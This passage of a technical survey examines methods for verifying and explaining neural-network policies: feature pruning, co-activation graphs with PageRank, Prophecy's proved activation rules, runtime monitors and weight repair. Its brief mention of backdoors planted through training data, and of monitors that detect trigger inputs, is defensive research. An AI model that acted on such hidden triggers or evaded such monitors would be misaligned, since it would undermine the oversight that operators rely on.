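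In Avoidance, the feature *x* is a position. After pruning, the policy acts as if that coordinate were 0 wherever the agent is, which may account for some of the fall from 0.68 to 0.25. For the taxi's fuel level, zero means an empty tank, which ends the episode, so the policy never had to choose an action with that input during training. The number of finished jobs is zero until the first passenger gets out, so pruning that feature cannot affect the first job.

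A common alternative is to replace the feature with its mean μᵢ over the reachable states, which only requires adding wᵢμᵢ to the biases when wᵢ is set to zero. The mean can also be an odd value, such as half a passenger on board, so it is safer to try every value that the feature can take. Avoidance has 15,625 states, the number that three objects on a five-by-five grid would produce, which suggests that *x* has five values. If the probability of avoiding a collision is near 0.25 for all five, the policy depends on the information in *x*. If it is near 0.6 for most of them, most of the drop came from the specific value zero rather than from losing that information.

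The choice of fixed value can change the conclusion. When Gross fixed the year in the bridge study, only years from the final budget cycle changed the failure probability. An experimenter who tried only one year could have concluded either that the policy needs the date or that it does not.

*COOL-MC: Verifying and Explaining RL Policies for Platelet Inventory Management* (2026) applies feature pruning to a larger model. Gross trained a policy to order platelets for a blood bank. Platelets expire within about five days, and five of the features, x₁ to x₅, count the units in stock by days left before expiry. Under the trained policy, the bank has a 2.9% probability of running out of platelets within 200 steps. The chain for this query has 5,209 states, compared with about 1.7 million in the MDP. Gross pruned one feature at a time and found that removing x₄ or x₅, which count the freshest stock,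 increased the risk of running out by far the most.

Gross notes that pruning a feature amounts to giving the policy a constant input. Here the constant is zero, as if the bank had no fresh stock. A sensible policy with this input should order more and run out less often, but the opposite happened. One possible cause is COOL-MC's alphabetical rule for replacing unavailable actions. An order that would overfill the store is unavailable, and the rule would replace it with an order of zero units. A policy that underestimates the stock could then order too much and receive nothing. Counting how often the rule applies before and after pruning would show whether this explains the result.

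The platelet study also ranks features by shuffling, as the sepsis study did. Shuffling uses only values that occur in the data, and it also ranks the age of the stock first. The two methods are good evidence that the policy's orders depend on the age of the stock. They do not both support the claim about shortages, because a changed order need not change the probability of a shortage. To test that claim, Gross could draw x₅ at random from its observed values at every step. The policy would then be stochastic, so the weighted chain for stochastic policies would give the exact probability of a shortage.

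### States that only the pruned policy reaches

A pruned policy can also fail in states that the original policy never reached. Suppose that removing one neuron makes the taxi take a wrong turn on its first trip. It then reaches a part of the grid with less fuel than the original policy ever had there, and wanders until it runs out. VERINTER would report a large rise in the probability of an empty tank, but the neuron may have mattered only for that one turn.

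The recovery states of Gangopadhyay and colleagues suggest a way to check this. After the wrong turn, the experimenter switches back to the original network. If the taxi still runs out of fuel, the original network could not recover from there either, so the failure is poor evidence that the neuron is related to fuel.

A more direct test uses a hybrid policy, which applies the pruned network when fuel is below 4 and the original network otherwise. The hybrid picks one action for each state, so a model checker can still verify it. If the neuron responds to low fuel, pruning it only in low-fuel states should cause most of the damage seen when it is pruned everywhere, and pruning it only in the other states should cause little.

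Replacing actions instead of weights can narrow the search further. In the platelet study, Gross changed every order of 14 units to an order of 6, rebuilt the chain, and found that the probabilities of an empty store and a full store barely changed. A neuron that only switches the policy between these two orders can therefore have little effect on either formula.

### Co-activation graphs

Pruning tests a group of neurons that someone has already chosen. Co-activation graphs are a way to find candidates. Horta, Tiddi and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting knowledge from Deep Neural Networks through graph analysis*, developed them for image classifiers, following neuroscientists who analyse the brain as a network. Gross and Spieker (2025), in *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, adapted them to policies with a known verdict:

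1. Check the formula, and collect the set *S* of states in the chain for that formula.
2. Run the network on every state in *S*, and record the activation of every neuron.
3. For each pair of neurons *i* and *j*, compute the correlation Wᵢⱼ of their activations over *S*.
4. Treat the neurons as the nodes of a graph, and Wᵢⱼ as the weight of the link between *i* and *j*.
5. Rank the neurons by PageRank, and divide them into communities.
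6. Repeat this for another formula or another group of states, and compare the results.

PageRank is the measure that Google first used to rank web pages. With *N* neurons, the score of neuron *i* is

PR(i) = (1 − d)/N + d · Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ PR(j)/D(j),

where D(j) is the sum of the weights of all of *j*'s links and *d* is usually 0.85. A neuron scores highly if it correlates strongly with other neurons that score highly.

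To find communities, Gross and Spieker use the Louvain algorithm, which looks for the division with the highest modularity

Q = (1/2m) · Σᵢⱼ (Wᵢⱼ − D(i)D(j)/2m) · δ(cᵢ, cⱼ).

Here *m* is the total weight of all links, and δ(cᵢ, cⱼ) is 1 if *i* and *j* are in the same community and 0 otherwise. The formula compares the weight inside communities with the weight expected if the same totals were spread at random. Two groups of equal total weight with no links between them have a modularity of 0.5.

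Take three neurons with these activations in four states:

| State | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The correlation is 0.8 between A and B, 0.4 between A and C, and 0.2 between B and C. The sums of the links are therefore D(A) = 1.2, D(B) = 1.0 and D(C) = 0.6. Solving the three PageRank equations gives about 0.42 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.23 for C. For A, the check is

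0.05 + 0.85 × (0.8/1.0 × 0.352 + 0.4/0.6 × 0.229) ≈ 0.42.

Putting A and B in one community and C in another gives

Q = 1.6/2.8 − (2.2/2.8)² − (0.6/2.8)² ≈ −0.09.

Keeping all three together gives 0, so the algorithm doesn't split them. (No division of just three neurons can have a positive modularity if all correlations are positive.)

### Correlation and use

Now suppose the next layer uses only C, and the output for driving to the gas station is 3C. Removing A or B doesn't change the output, but PageRank puts A first and C last because the ranking depends only on activations, not on the weights applied to them.

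Adding the output to the graph as a fourth node helps only a little. The output correlates perfectly with C, so C's score rises to about 0.263. But A still ranks first at 0.267, although the output does not depend on A.

The same scores result if the fourth node is a copy of C in the same layer, with C and the copy each taking half of C's outgoing weight. This change lifts C from last place to nearly first without changing the network's function. It also makes C less important in one respect, because removing C no longer removes all of its effect. PageRank thus tends to give higher scores to neurons with near-copies, which are often the ones whose removal affects the network least. It does avoid the rescaling problem that affects pruning by size, since multiplying a neuron's activation by a positive number does not change its correlations.

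Even so, there is some evidence that the ranking is useful. Horta and colleagues removed neurons one by one from three image classifiers and measured accuracy as they went. Accuracy fell sharply when they removed the neurons with the highest PageRank first, but stayed stable for longer when they started with the lowest. The second order serves as a control, because it rules out the possibility that removing any neurons would have done the same damage.

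Horta and colleagues also ranked neurons by D, the plain sum of each neuron's links, but the results were inconsistent and harder to explain. For the classifier of clothing images, the pattern was reversed. They point out that a neuron can have a low D and a high PageRank. But the two measures are usually close in a graph whose links have no direction, and with *d* = 1 PageRank is exactly proportional to D. In the three-neuron example, the shares of D are 0.43, 0.36 and 0.21, almost the same as the PageRank scores. If such similar rankings can lead to opposite results, the outcome may depend on small details of the order in which neurons are removed.

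The treatment of weak and negative correlations also matters. Horta and colleagues dropped every link below 0.3 and acknowledged that this biases the results. Gross and Spieker do not mention a threshold. Without one, a neuron with links of 0.5 and −0.5 has D = 0, so the PageRank formula divides by zero.

### The taxi's graphs

Gross and Spieker built graphs for two formulas about one taxi policy, P=1 (F jobs=1) and P=1 (F jobs=2), which require the taxi to finish one job and two jobs, respectively, with probability 1. They then divided the states for the two-job formula into critical and non-critical ones. A state was critical if the policy's highest and lowest outputs differed by at least 100.

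| | One job | Two jobs | Critical | Non-critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | 12 | 206 | 22 | 184 |
| Modularity | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Layer of the top neuron | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Top features | Fuel, destination (x), jobs done | Destination, jobs done | Destination, passenger on board | Destination, taxi's x-coordinate |

The communities for one job and two jobs overlapped by about 97%, and those for critical and non-critical states by about 93%. Gross and Spieker conclude that largely the same regions of the network handle both cases.

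"Relating Logical Safety Specifications to the Structure of Neural Network Policies" tests its feature rankings by pruning. Removing the passenger's destination and the number of finished jobs together lowered the probability of finishing two jobs from 1 to 0.25. The paper interprets this as the taxi picking one of the four possible destinations at random, which a deterministic policy can't do. The taxi could instead always drive to the destination of the first job, which never varies. It would then also be right for one in four of the next passengers.

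Removing the fuel level, the destination's x-coordinate and the number of finished jobs lowered the probability for the one-job formula to 0. The number of finished jobs is 0 during the first job anyway, so removing it can't have contributed. The drop came from removing the other two features. With the fuel level removed, the policy received the same reading as for an empty tank.

These checks confirm, as expected, that the taxi policy depends on the passenger's destination. They do not test the ranking of the hidden neurons, which is what the graph adds to feature pruning. Horta and colleagues had removed low-ranked neurons for comparison, but Gross and Spieker did not report doing the same with features. A proper test would check whether removing the ten highest-ranked hidden neurons changes the probability more than removing the ten lowest-ranked, or nearly any random ten from the same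 layers.

### Twelve states and 97% overlap

The one-job graph is based on only 12 states. The first passenger's location and destination are fixed, and the taxi's movements involve no chance, so these states must consist of a single route and any states directly after the first drop-off. Along a route, fuel falls by one unit at almost every step, so any two neurons whose activations change steadily over time will correlate, whatever they compute. The destination and the number of finished jobs do not change until the drop-off, so their high rank can come only from the states at the end, where the taxi has already satisfied the formula.

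Twelve states would be too few to estimate correlations reliably even if the states were unrelated to each other. By chance alone, about one in six pairs of unrelated neurons would have a correlation above 0.3. With 206 unrelated states, almost none would. The difference in modularity (0.29 versus 0.25) could therefore come from the number of states rather than the formulas. One could test this by drawing many sets of 12 from the 206 states, including sets that form a route, and computing the modularity of each. If values around 0.29 are common, the formulas are not needed to explain the difference.

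The 97% overlap also has two possible explanations. The network may use the same neurons for both formulas, which would make sense, since a taxi can't finish two jobs without finishing one. Or the method may give nearly the same communities whatever the formula. The other comparisons point towards the second explanation. Critical and non-critical states have no members in common, but their communities still overlap by 93%. Gross and Spieker also analysed a cleaning robot, using one formula about running out of energy and another about switching rooms wrongly. The communities for these formulas overlapped by 95%, and the feature rankings were identical.

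High overlap can arise by chance when communities differ greatly in size. If one community contains 95% of the neurons in both graphs, two completely unrelated divisions will still agree on

0.95² + 0.05² ≈ 90.5%

of them. A useful baseline would be to split the 206 states into random halves, build a graph from each, and measure the overlap. If the halves also overlap by about 97%, the communities describe the network in general, and an engineer can't use them to separate the neurons for one formula from those for another.

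Gross and Spieker found that hidden layer 2 was the most relevant on average, and suggest that the network has mostly made its decision by that point. The VERINTER analysis showed no dominant layer in the taxi's network. The two findings are compatible, because a layer whose neurons are nearly copies of each other would have high correlations and also tolerate pruning well.

### Training seeds and later studies

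The taxi results come from single trained policies, and another random start might give a different ranking. An experimenter could train ten policies that all satisfy the formula and repeat the analysis on each. Features and layers can be compared across the ten, but individual neurons cannot. If fuel ranks first in nine of them, the ranking is a finding about how such policies learn to drive. The top neuron's position in one network matters little if the top neuron is in a different layer each time.

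Gross's later studies add only some of the missing controls. The sepsis and platelet studies use shuffling as a second measure alongside feature pruning, and the main results of the two measures agree. But each study prunes one input at a time in a single trained policy. Neither compares random groups of hidden neurons, so they do not show where in the network the safe behaviour comes from. Certified patching deals with the choice of replacement value more thoroughly than any list of constants, because it proves that a subnetwork matches the full network over a whole range of replacement values.

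The remaining controls should take little computing time for small policies. A network with 64 hidden neurons has 2,016 pairs of hidden neurons. COOL-MC took 2.5 seconds to build and check a chain of 123 states for Freeway, so a chain the size of the taxi's should take about five seconds. At that rate, removing each pair in turn and recomputing the probability would take less than three hours.

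## Rules over neuron activations that imply the required output

A layer rule is a condition on the activations of one layer that implies a required property of the output, for example that the taxi drives towards the gas station. A verifier can check such a rule because the output depends only on the activations. The feature-guided rules described earlier have the same kind of condition, but they imply that a feature is present in an image, which depends on how people label images. Pruning and co-activation graphs measure or rank the parts of a network and don't produce a statement that a verifier could prove.

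*Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019) introduced these rules with a prototype of Prophecy, which Gopinath and colleagues turned into a complete tool in 2025.

### A rule in a small network

A rule starts from an activation pattern σ, which marks some neurons as on and some as off, and leaves the others open. An input matches the pattern if it puts the neurons in those states. If F(x) is the network's output for the input *x*, the pattern is a rule for an output property P when

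σ(x) ⟹ P(F(x)) for every input *x*.

The support of a pattern is the probability that an input matches it or, in practice, the number of matching inputs in a dataset.

The 2019 paper illustrates this with a network that has two inputs, two hidden layers and no biases:

a₁ = relu(x₁ − x₂), a₂ = relu(x₁ + x₂)

b₁ = relu(0.5a₁ − 0.2a₂), b₂ = relu(−0.5a₁ + 0.1a₂)

y₁ = b₁ − b₂, y₂ = b₂ − b₁

The network's answer is class 1 if y₁ is larger than y₂. The input (1, −1) gives a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 0, which give b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0. The outputs are then y₁ = 1 and y₂ = −1, so the answer is class 1.

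The pattern "a₁ on, a₂ off" implies class 1 for every input that matches it. When a₂ is off, its value is 0, so b₁ = relu(0.5a₁) and b₂ = relu(−0.5a₁). When a₁ is also on, b₁ is positive and b₂ is 0, so y₁ = 0.5a₁ and y₂ = −0.5a₁. Both conditions are necessary because the input (4, 3) turns both neurons on and gives class 2, while (−1, 0) turns both off and leaves the outputs tied at 0.

For a policy, the classes are actions. The fuel test in the first section used a neuron with activation relu(fuel − 3), which is off exactly when the tank holds fewer than 4 units. If a verifier proved the rule that the taxi drives towards the station whenever this neuron is off, the rule would connect a term of the formula to an action through the neuron. Rescaling the neurons misleads pruning by size, but it does not affect such a rule because it never changes whether a neuron is on.

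### Convex regions and their unions

A pattern is closed if, for every neuron in it, it also contains all the neurons that feed into that one. The pattern "a₁ on, a₂ off" is closed because only the inputs feed into a₁ and a₂. It matches the inputs for which

x₁ − x₂ > 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0,

a quarter of the plane.

Gopinath and colleagues prove that the inputs satisfying a closed pattern form a convex region, meaning that the region contains the straight line between any two of its points. A closed pattern fixes the state of every neuron that feeds into the ones it contains. As in a verifier's case splits, fixing these states makes the computation linear, so each neuron in the pattern receives a linear expression in the inputs. Every "on" becomes an inequality W·x + b > 0 and every "off" becomes W·x + b ≤ 0. The region is convex because it consists of the inputs that satisfy all these linear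 inequalities.

A pattern that fixes only later-layer neurons can allow different combinations of earlier neurons to be on. For example, "b₁ on, b₂ off" also implies class 1. It requires a₁ to be on, but a₂ can be on or off. If a₂ is off, the pattern matches the same quarter of the plane as before. If a₂ is on, it matches the region where x₁ + x₂ > 0 and 0.3x₁ > 0.7x₂. The pattern therefore describes the union of two convex regions. These form a single wedge, but a union can also consist of separate pieces. In the earlier network with h₁ = relu(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = relu(x₂ − x₁), a further neuron relu(h₁ + h₂ − 0.8) would be on in exactly the two triangles of unsafe inputs, at opposite corners of the square.

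If inputs are equally likely in every direction, the first-layer rule has a support of 25% and the second-layer rule about 44%. The second-layer rule covers every input in class 1, so checking it is equivalent to checking the output. Gopinath and colleagues warn that this can happen in layers close to the output. Closed patterns are often too specific instead. In a digit classifier with ten layers of ten neurons, one closed pattern for the digit 9 fixed all 100 neurons and matched a single training image.

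### Learning and proving a rule

Prophecy finds candidate rules as feature-guided analysis does, by fitting a decision tree to the recorded activations of one layer. Here, the tree predicts the network's answer, or whether the output has the required property. Prophecy keeps only the pure paths, on which all training inputs have the same label, and measures each candidate's precision and recall on other inputs. It then uses a verifier to try to prove the candidate with the largest support.

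The 2019 version used Reluplex for the proof, and the 2025 version uses a later verifier called Marabou. The proof matters because a pure path fits the data without necessarily being true. The 2019 paper gives these five inputs for the small network:

| Input | a₁ | a₂ | Class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | on | off | yes |
| (1, 0) | on | on | yes |
| (0, 1) | off | on | no |
| (4, 3) | on | on | no |
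| (1, −1) | on | off | yes |

The tree in the paper yields "a₁ on, a₂ off". The usual purity measures would favour splitting on a₂ first, and that tree would stop there because both inputs with a₂ off are in class 1. Its candidate rule, "a₂ off implies class 1", fits all five inputs but is false for (−1, 0).

When a verifier finds such a counterexample, Gopinath and colleagues strengthen the candidate by adding every neuron of the layer that has the same state for all the matching inputs. In this example, that adds "a₁ on", and the proof succeeds. When a proof still fails after this step, they fix every neuron in the layer to its state for one matching input. If the proof fails again, they discard the candidate.

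As with probes, a proved rule may still refer to neurons that the network does not use. Suppose the first layer had a third neuron, a₃, that was a copy of a₁ but had outgoing weights of 0. The pattern "a₃ on, a₂ off" would imply class 1 for every input, although removing a₃ would change nothing. An engineer who wants to exclude such rules can have the verifier check the stronger claim that the rule holds for any activations that fit the pattern, including ones that no input produces. The rule with a₁ still holds under this check, but the rule with a₃ fails because a₁ can be 0 while a₃ is on.

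### Splitting the ACAS Xu proofs

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that every input in a region A gives an output with property B. A layer rule σ can split this into two smaller proofs:

A ⟹ σ and σ ⟹ B.

Showing that every input in a region satisfies the rule involves only the layers up to the one in the rule. Once the engineer has shown that the rule implies the required output, they can reuse that result for any other region that requires the same output.

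Gopinath and colleagues tried this on one of the ACAS Xu networks. They chose three properties that require the advisory "clear of conflict" for distant intruders and extracted patterns from 384,221 inputs. The best pattern for all three was in the fifth of six hidden layers and matched about 109,000 inputs.

| | Direct proof with Reluplex | Proof with the help of the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Property 1 | 31 minutes | 7 minutes |
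| Property 2 | no result in 12 hours | 1 hour for part of the region; longest job for the rest 2 hours 10 minutes |
| Property 3 | 5 hours | 6 minutes for part of the region; longest job for the rest 1 hour 30 minutes |

Only property 1 follows the two-part scheme. The pattern matched all 195 training inputs in its region, but it implied the advisory only after the researchers strengthened it to fix 48 of the layer's 50 neurons. Proving this implication took 5 minutes, and proving that the whole region matches the strengthened pattern took 2. The saving is large even after adding the 4.5 minutes spent learning the trees for all six layers.

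The result also shows that the same 48 neurons are in the same states throughout the region, which spans intruders from 36,000 to 60,760 feet away and a wide range of speeds. But these are 48 out of 50 neurons, so listing them does little to identify which ones are responsible for the output. The strengthened pattern may also match far fewer inputs than the original pattern's support of 109,000.

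For properties 2 and 3, the pattern matched only 5,276 of 7,618 and 256 of 441 training inputs in the region, respectively. The researchers used the matching inputs to divide the region into cases and proved the advisory directly for each case, running the jobs in parallel. The rule guided the search but was not a step in the proof. The running times are hard to compare, because the longest parallel job may take much less time than all the jobs combined. Splitting the region may also speed up current verifiers less than it sped up Reluplex.

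To produce rules in terms of the inputs, Gopinath and colleagues also proved 3,600 closed patterns, at about a minute each, and used linear programming to find a box of inputs inside each region. One box requires "clear of conflict" when

39,688 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760

1.57 ≤ θ ≤ 1.59

ψ = −3.14

491 ≤ v_own ≤ 1,176

242 ≤ v_int ≤ 382.

An engineer can read this, but it applies to only one value of the intruder's relative heading, ψ. Sixteen of the 20 boxes the paper lists are also limited to a single value of ψ. The method lets each feature vary only as far as it does in the matching data, so a feature with one recorded value gets no range.

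If proved rules covered all 252 states that the taxi can reach, they would determine the action in each state, and therefore the induced chain and the verdict. Whether the rules also explained the network would depend on how many were needed. The 2019 paper lists 6,084 patterns for the five advisories at layer 5 alone, far too many for a person to use as an explanation.

### What the Marabou proofs cover

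The 2025 version of Prophecy also allows conditions with thresholds, such as "neuron 5 exceeds 2,202.6". The verifier's proof now covers two boxes built from the training inputs that match the rule, rather than every possible input that matches it. One box runs from the lowest to the highest recorded value of each input feature, and the other does the same for each neuron in the layer.

In the small network, the inputs (0, −1) and (1, −1) match "a₁ on, a₂ off". The input box around them is the line segment where x₁ is between 0 and 1 and x₂ is −1. The rule is true on a quarter of the plane, but the proof would cover only this segment and would miss other inputs that match the rule, such as (−2, −3).

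If the proof fails or runs out of time, Prophecy shrinks the boxes. It first fixes all the neurons in the layer to their values for one matching input. This makes the result trivial, because the later layers receive only those values and must give the same output. If the attempt still fails, Prophecy also fixes the input itself. The proof then shows only what running the network on that input would show. A report that Prophecy "proved" a rule therefore means little unless the proof succeeded on the first attempt.

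In one of two examples from a network that classifies digits, Gopinath and colleagues used Marabou to prove a rule for the digit 5 on the first attempt, in 15 seconds. The rule matches 4,332 training images and has 100% precision and 78% recall on test images. But its conditions concern the last layer, whose ten neurons appear to be the scores for the ten digits. The rule requires the score for 5 to exceed 2,202.6 and sets upper limits below that on eight of the other nine scores. If the neurons are the scores, these limits already guarantee that 5 scores higher than those eight digits, and only the comparison with 9, which has a limit of 2,664, required any proof.

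A rule for the digit 2 is more informative because it uses the on/off states of an earlier layer with 32 neurons. It was also much harder to prove. In 20 minutes, Marabou showed that the network would not output 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9 within the boxes, but it ran out of time on 0, 1 and 3. An incomplete result can still be useful if the excluded outputs are the dangerous ones.

### Rules for a large model

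Gopinath and colleagues also applied Prophecy to CLIP, the image and text model used earlier to supply concepts. They used 400 images of cars and trucks that CLIP classified correctly and 97 that it misclassified, and recorded 263,168 activations per image from one layer. Prophecy produced one rule for correct answers and one for errors. Both had 100% precision on the training images, but on test images precision fell to 67% for correct answers and 36% for errors.

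Even these figures overstate how well the rules separate correct answers from errors. The reported percentages imply a test set of 100 correctly classified images and 49 errors, so a rule that matched every image would also have a precision of 67% for correct answers. The rule for correct answers matched 69 of the 100 correctly classified images and 34 of the 49 errors, about 69% of each. The rule for errors matched 4 of the 49 errors (8%) and 7 of the 100 correctly classified images (7%).

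The perfect training precision is not evidence either, because Prophecy keeps only pure paths. With 263,168 activations and about 350 training images, a decision tree can easily find thresholds that separate the two groups by chance. These numbers do not support Gopinath and colleagues' view that the rules show potential for capturing the logic behind CLIP's answers. To expose the problem with a shuffled control, one could assign the labels "correct" and "wrong" to the training images at random, refit the tree, and check whether it finds rules with similar support.

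### Input features that force a sequence of actions

Rules can also be stated over input features instead of neurons. For a single decision, a set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their current values forces the same action, whatever values the other features take. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2023) extends this to several steps. Given a recorded run of *k* steps, the method searches for features of the visited states that, when fixed at their recorded values, force the policy to repeat all *k* actions. The other features may vary, but each state must be a possible successor of the one before.

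This last condition can make explanations much smaller. Suppose one feature is enough to determine the action and never changes during a run. Explaining two steps separately gives an explanation with two features, one for each step. But fixing the feature in the first state also fixes it in the second, so the explanation needs only one.

A set is minimal if removing any feature makes it insufficient, and minimum if no smaller sufficient set exists. Bassan and colleagues compared four methods of finding such sets:

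- Joint: put *k* copies of the network into one query for the verifier.
- Separate: explain each step alone and combine the results.
- Incremental: remove features from the first state while all later states remain fixed, then continue with the second state, and so on. Only the action at the current step can be the first to change, so each query needs just one copy of the network.
- Reversed: find the sets of features whose alteration can change some action, working backwards through the run. A sufficient set must contain at least one feature from each of these, so the smallest set that does so is the minimum explanation.

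They tested the methods on 931 runs of GridWorld, in which an agent with eight input features per step moves to a target while avoiding obstacles:

| Goal | Method | Average time | Average size | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joint | 304 s | 33 | 98% |
| Minimal | Separate | 1 s | 34 | 99.9% |
| Minimal | Incremental | 1 s | 18 | 99.7% |
| Minimum | Joint | 405 s | 14 | 29.8% |
| Minimum | Separate | 4 s | 35 | 98.3% |
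| Minimum | Incremental | 1,396 s | 7 | 17.9% |
| Minimum | Reversed | 39 s | 7 | 99.7% |

The separate method is fast but does not guarantee a minimal set for the whole run. The joint method should also find minimum sets, but it returned up to 32 features on the runs it solved, while the reversed method needed at most 16 on nearly all runs. At least some of the joint method's sets were therefore probably not minimum.

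In one run of eight steps, 5 of the 64 feature values were enough to determine the agent's whole path. These were some of its location readings at the start and one sensor reading at the sixth step. This result partly reflects the environment, because once the starting position and the first action are fixed, the rules of the grid determine the next position, and the later location readings add no information.

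An engineer could apply the method to a run that ends in an accident and learn which input readings were enough to make the policy act as it did. The result would explain that run but would not give the probability of an accident, which depends on many runs. The method also identifies inputs rather than neurons, though Bassan and colleagues mention hidden-layer features as a possible extension. They say that the method still has to scale beyond simple policies.

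Each check of a candidate set requires a proof about the network, and the number of checks grows with the number of inputs. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) reduces the computation by merging neurons into a much smaller network, tracking the error this introduces, and running the checks there. For discrete states, *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) uses exact search to find the connected region of states around the current one where the policy's action stays the same, along with the smallest changes to the state that alter the action. It treats the network as a black box.

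*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) focuses the proof on one dangerous mistake, such as confusing a stop sign with a 60 km/h sign, which is far worse than confusing it with "no passing". Its method, ViTaX, ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect the choice between the two classes, then uses a binary search to find how many pixels from the top of the ranking can change by up to ε without the dangerous class overtaking the correct one. This takes about log₂ *n* proofs for *n* pixels. The guarantee covers only that pair of classes, so the answer could still change to a third class, and it applies to one image at a time, not a sequence of decisions.

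### Monitoring the policy while it runs

Activation rules can also serve as a monitor. Prophecy learns rules for correct and incorrect answers at several layers, then counts how many of each a new input matches. It reports "correct" or "incorrect" depending on which count is larger, and "uncertain" if they are equal. Using the stored decision trees directly, instead of searching through a list of rules, cut the time by about 70% on average. AntidoteRT, a related tool, uses such patterns to detect inputs that trigger a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker planted through the training data.

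Because a policy has no list of correct answers to learn from, an engineer could use a model checker to compute the probability of an accident after each available action. The engineer can then label an action "incorrect" if it carries much more risk than the best one. The monitor could hand control to a backup when the policy's neuron activations match a rule for incorrect actions.

How much this helps depends on recall. For the digit network, a rule for errors had a precision of 80% and a recall of 30% on test images. Suppose a monitor caught 30% of a policy's fatal mistakes and the backup handled all of those safely. An error rate of 0.1% per step would fall to 0.07%, and the probability of at least one fatal mistake in 1,000 steps would fall from about 63% to

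1 − 0.9993^1000 ≈ 0.50.

This is still far from the 1% that a safety formula might allow.

In 2019, Gopinath and colleagues also used rules to speed up a digit classifier. If an input matched a rule at an early layer, they returned the output that the rule implied and skipped the remaining layers. With rules that were at least 98% accurate on validation images, this cut running time by 22% and lowered accuracy from 99.43% to 99.03%, which means about 70% more errors. Proved rules would avoid this loss wherever the proof applies.

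### Repairing weights

If a policy takes the wrong action, a layer rule can also provide a target for changing the weights. NNrepair, which Muhammad Usman and others presented in 2021, uses Prophecy's rules this way. It identifies suspicious neurons and adds an unknown correction to the weight of each connection leading into them. It then runs the network on examples of correct and incorrect behaviour to produce constraints on the corrections, which a solver tries to satisfy. NNrepair can change the weights of a middle layer or the last one.

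The small network shows the idea. Suppose that (4, 3) should belong to class 1. The rule "b₁ on, b₂ off implies class 1" gives the required states. For this input, a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 7, so corrections δ₁ and δ₂ to the two weights leaving a₂ must satisfy

0.5 + 7(−0.2 + δ₁) > 0 and −0.5 + 7(0.1 + δ₂) ≤ 0.

Changing the weights from −0.2 to −0.07 and from 0.1 to 0.07 is enough. The other four inputs in the earlier table keep their classes, but (10, 7), which no constraint covers, also moves from class 2 to class 1. In a policy, such side effects could change the action in other states, so the engineer would have to rebuild the chain and check the formula again.

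A repair method must also choose which decision to repair. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car already travelling too fast to stop before an obstacle. No action in that state prevents the collision, so the repair has to change an earlier action. The paper's method, ReachECO, computes the sets of states the system can reach at each step. When a set leads to an unsafe state, ReachECO searches for other actions that avoid the danger. If it finds none, it goes back one step and requires the new action to keep the system safe for one step longer. It also has to reconcile repairs, because two failures may require different actions in the same part of the state space.

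Kresse and colleagues prove that any controller ReachECO certifies is safe under the model's assumptions, and that the procedure always terminates. ReachECO repaired unsafe controllers in three continuous control tasks. However, it works on controllers that divide the state space into a finite number of cells and assign one action to each. The version they tested uses networks that convert exactly into Boolean circuits, so it can change the action in one cell without changing the others. A ReLU network lacks this separation because one weight can affect the action in many states.

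## Subnetworks proved to agree with the whole network

A proved layer rule shows that certain activations guarantee an output, but the rest of the network may still help produce it. A claim about a circuit goes further, because the circuit is supposed to produce the behaviour on its own. Researchers usually test a circuit by patching, which means replacing all activations outside the circuit with chosen values, and comparing its outputs with the network's on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead use the verifier α,β-CROWN to prove that a circuit's outputs stay close to the network's for every input in a continuous region, and they search for small circuits for which the proof succeeds.

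### Agreement over a region

Let N(x) be the network's outputs for the input *x*, and C(x) the circuit's outputs when every neuron outside it has a fixed value, usually zero. The circuit agrees with the network over a region R, with tolerance *d*, if

|Nᵢ(x) − Cᵢ(x)| ≤ d for every input *x* in R and every output *i*.

The earlier network has h₁ = relu(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = relu(x₂ − x₁) and y = h₁ + h₂. Suppose the circuit keeps h₁ and sets h₂ to 0. It matches the network exactly at (1, 0), (0.8, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.2), because h₂ is already 0 at these points. But suppose R contains all inputs with x₁ between 0.4 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 0.5. At (0.4, 0.5), the network gives 0.1 and the circuit gives 0, so the tolerance has to be at least 0.1. Over the whole unit square, it would have to be 1.

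Since a verifier analyses one network at a time, Hadad and colleagues join the network and the circuit into a single network. This combined network sends the same input to a full copy and to a second copy in which the neurons outside the circuit have constant values. The verifier then tries to prove that the two copies' outputs never differ by more than *d*. Sharing the input allows a tighter bound on the difference. In the example, each copy's output can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so bounding the outputs separately would allow a difference of 1. With a shared input, the difference is h₂, which is at most 0.1.

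A circuit might pass this test only because zero is a convenient value for the neurons outside it. Hadad and colleagues define a further test, which keeps *x* fixed and gives the neurons outside the circuit their activations from another input *z*. The circuit passes if its outputs stay within *d* of N(x) for every *z* in a region. The combined network for this test takes two inputs. One copy receives *z* and supplies the outside activations, while the other runs the circuit on *x*. A version with three copies also lets *x* vary and proves both kinds of agreement together.

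The patching test shows less when *z* is restricted to a narrow region around *x*, because the neurons outside the circuit then keep almost their normal values and still carry information about *x*. If *z* had to equal *x*, a circuit with no neurons would pass. One of the searches did return an empty circuit, possibly because the region for *z* was narrow, and Hadad and colleagues excluded that circuit from their results. To test whether five neurons make the taxi refuel, an engineer should run them on an input with a nearly empty tank and set the other neurons to their activations for a full tank.

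### From agreement to the chosen action

Agreement can connect a circuit to a specification that requires a certain action, through a margin like the one for pruned weights. Suppose every output of the circuit is within *d* of the network's, and the circuit's output for action *a* exceeds its output for action *b* by more than 2*d*. Then

Nₐ − N_b ≥ (Cₐ − d) − (C_b + d) = Cₐ − C_b − 2d > 0,

so the network's output for *a* is also the larger one.

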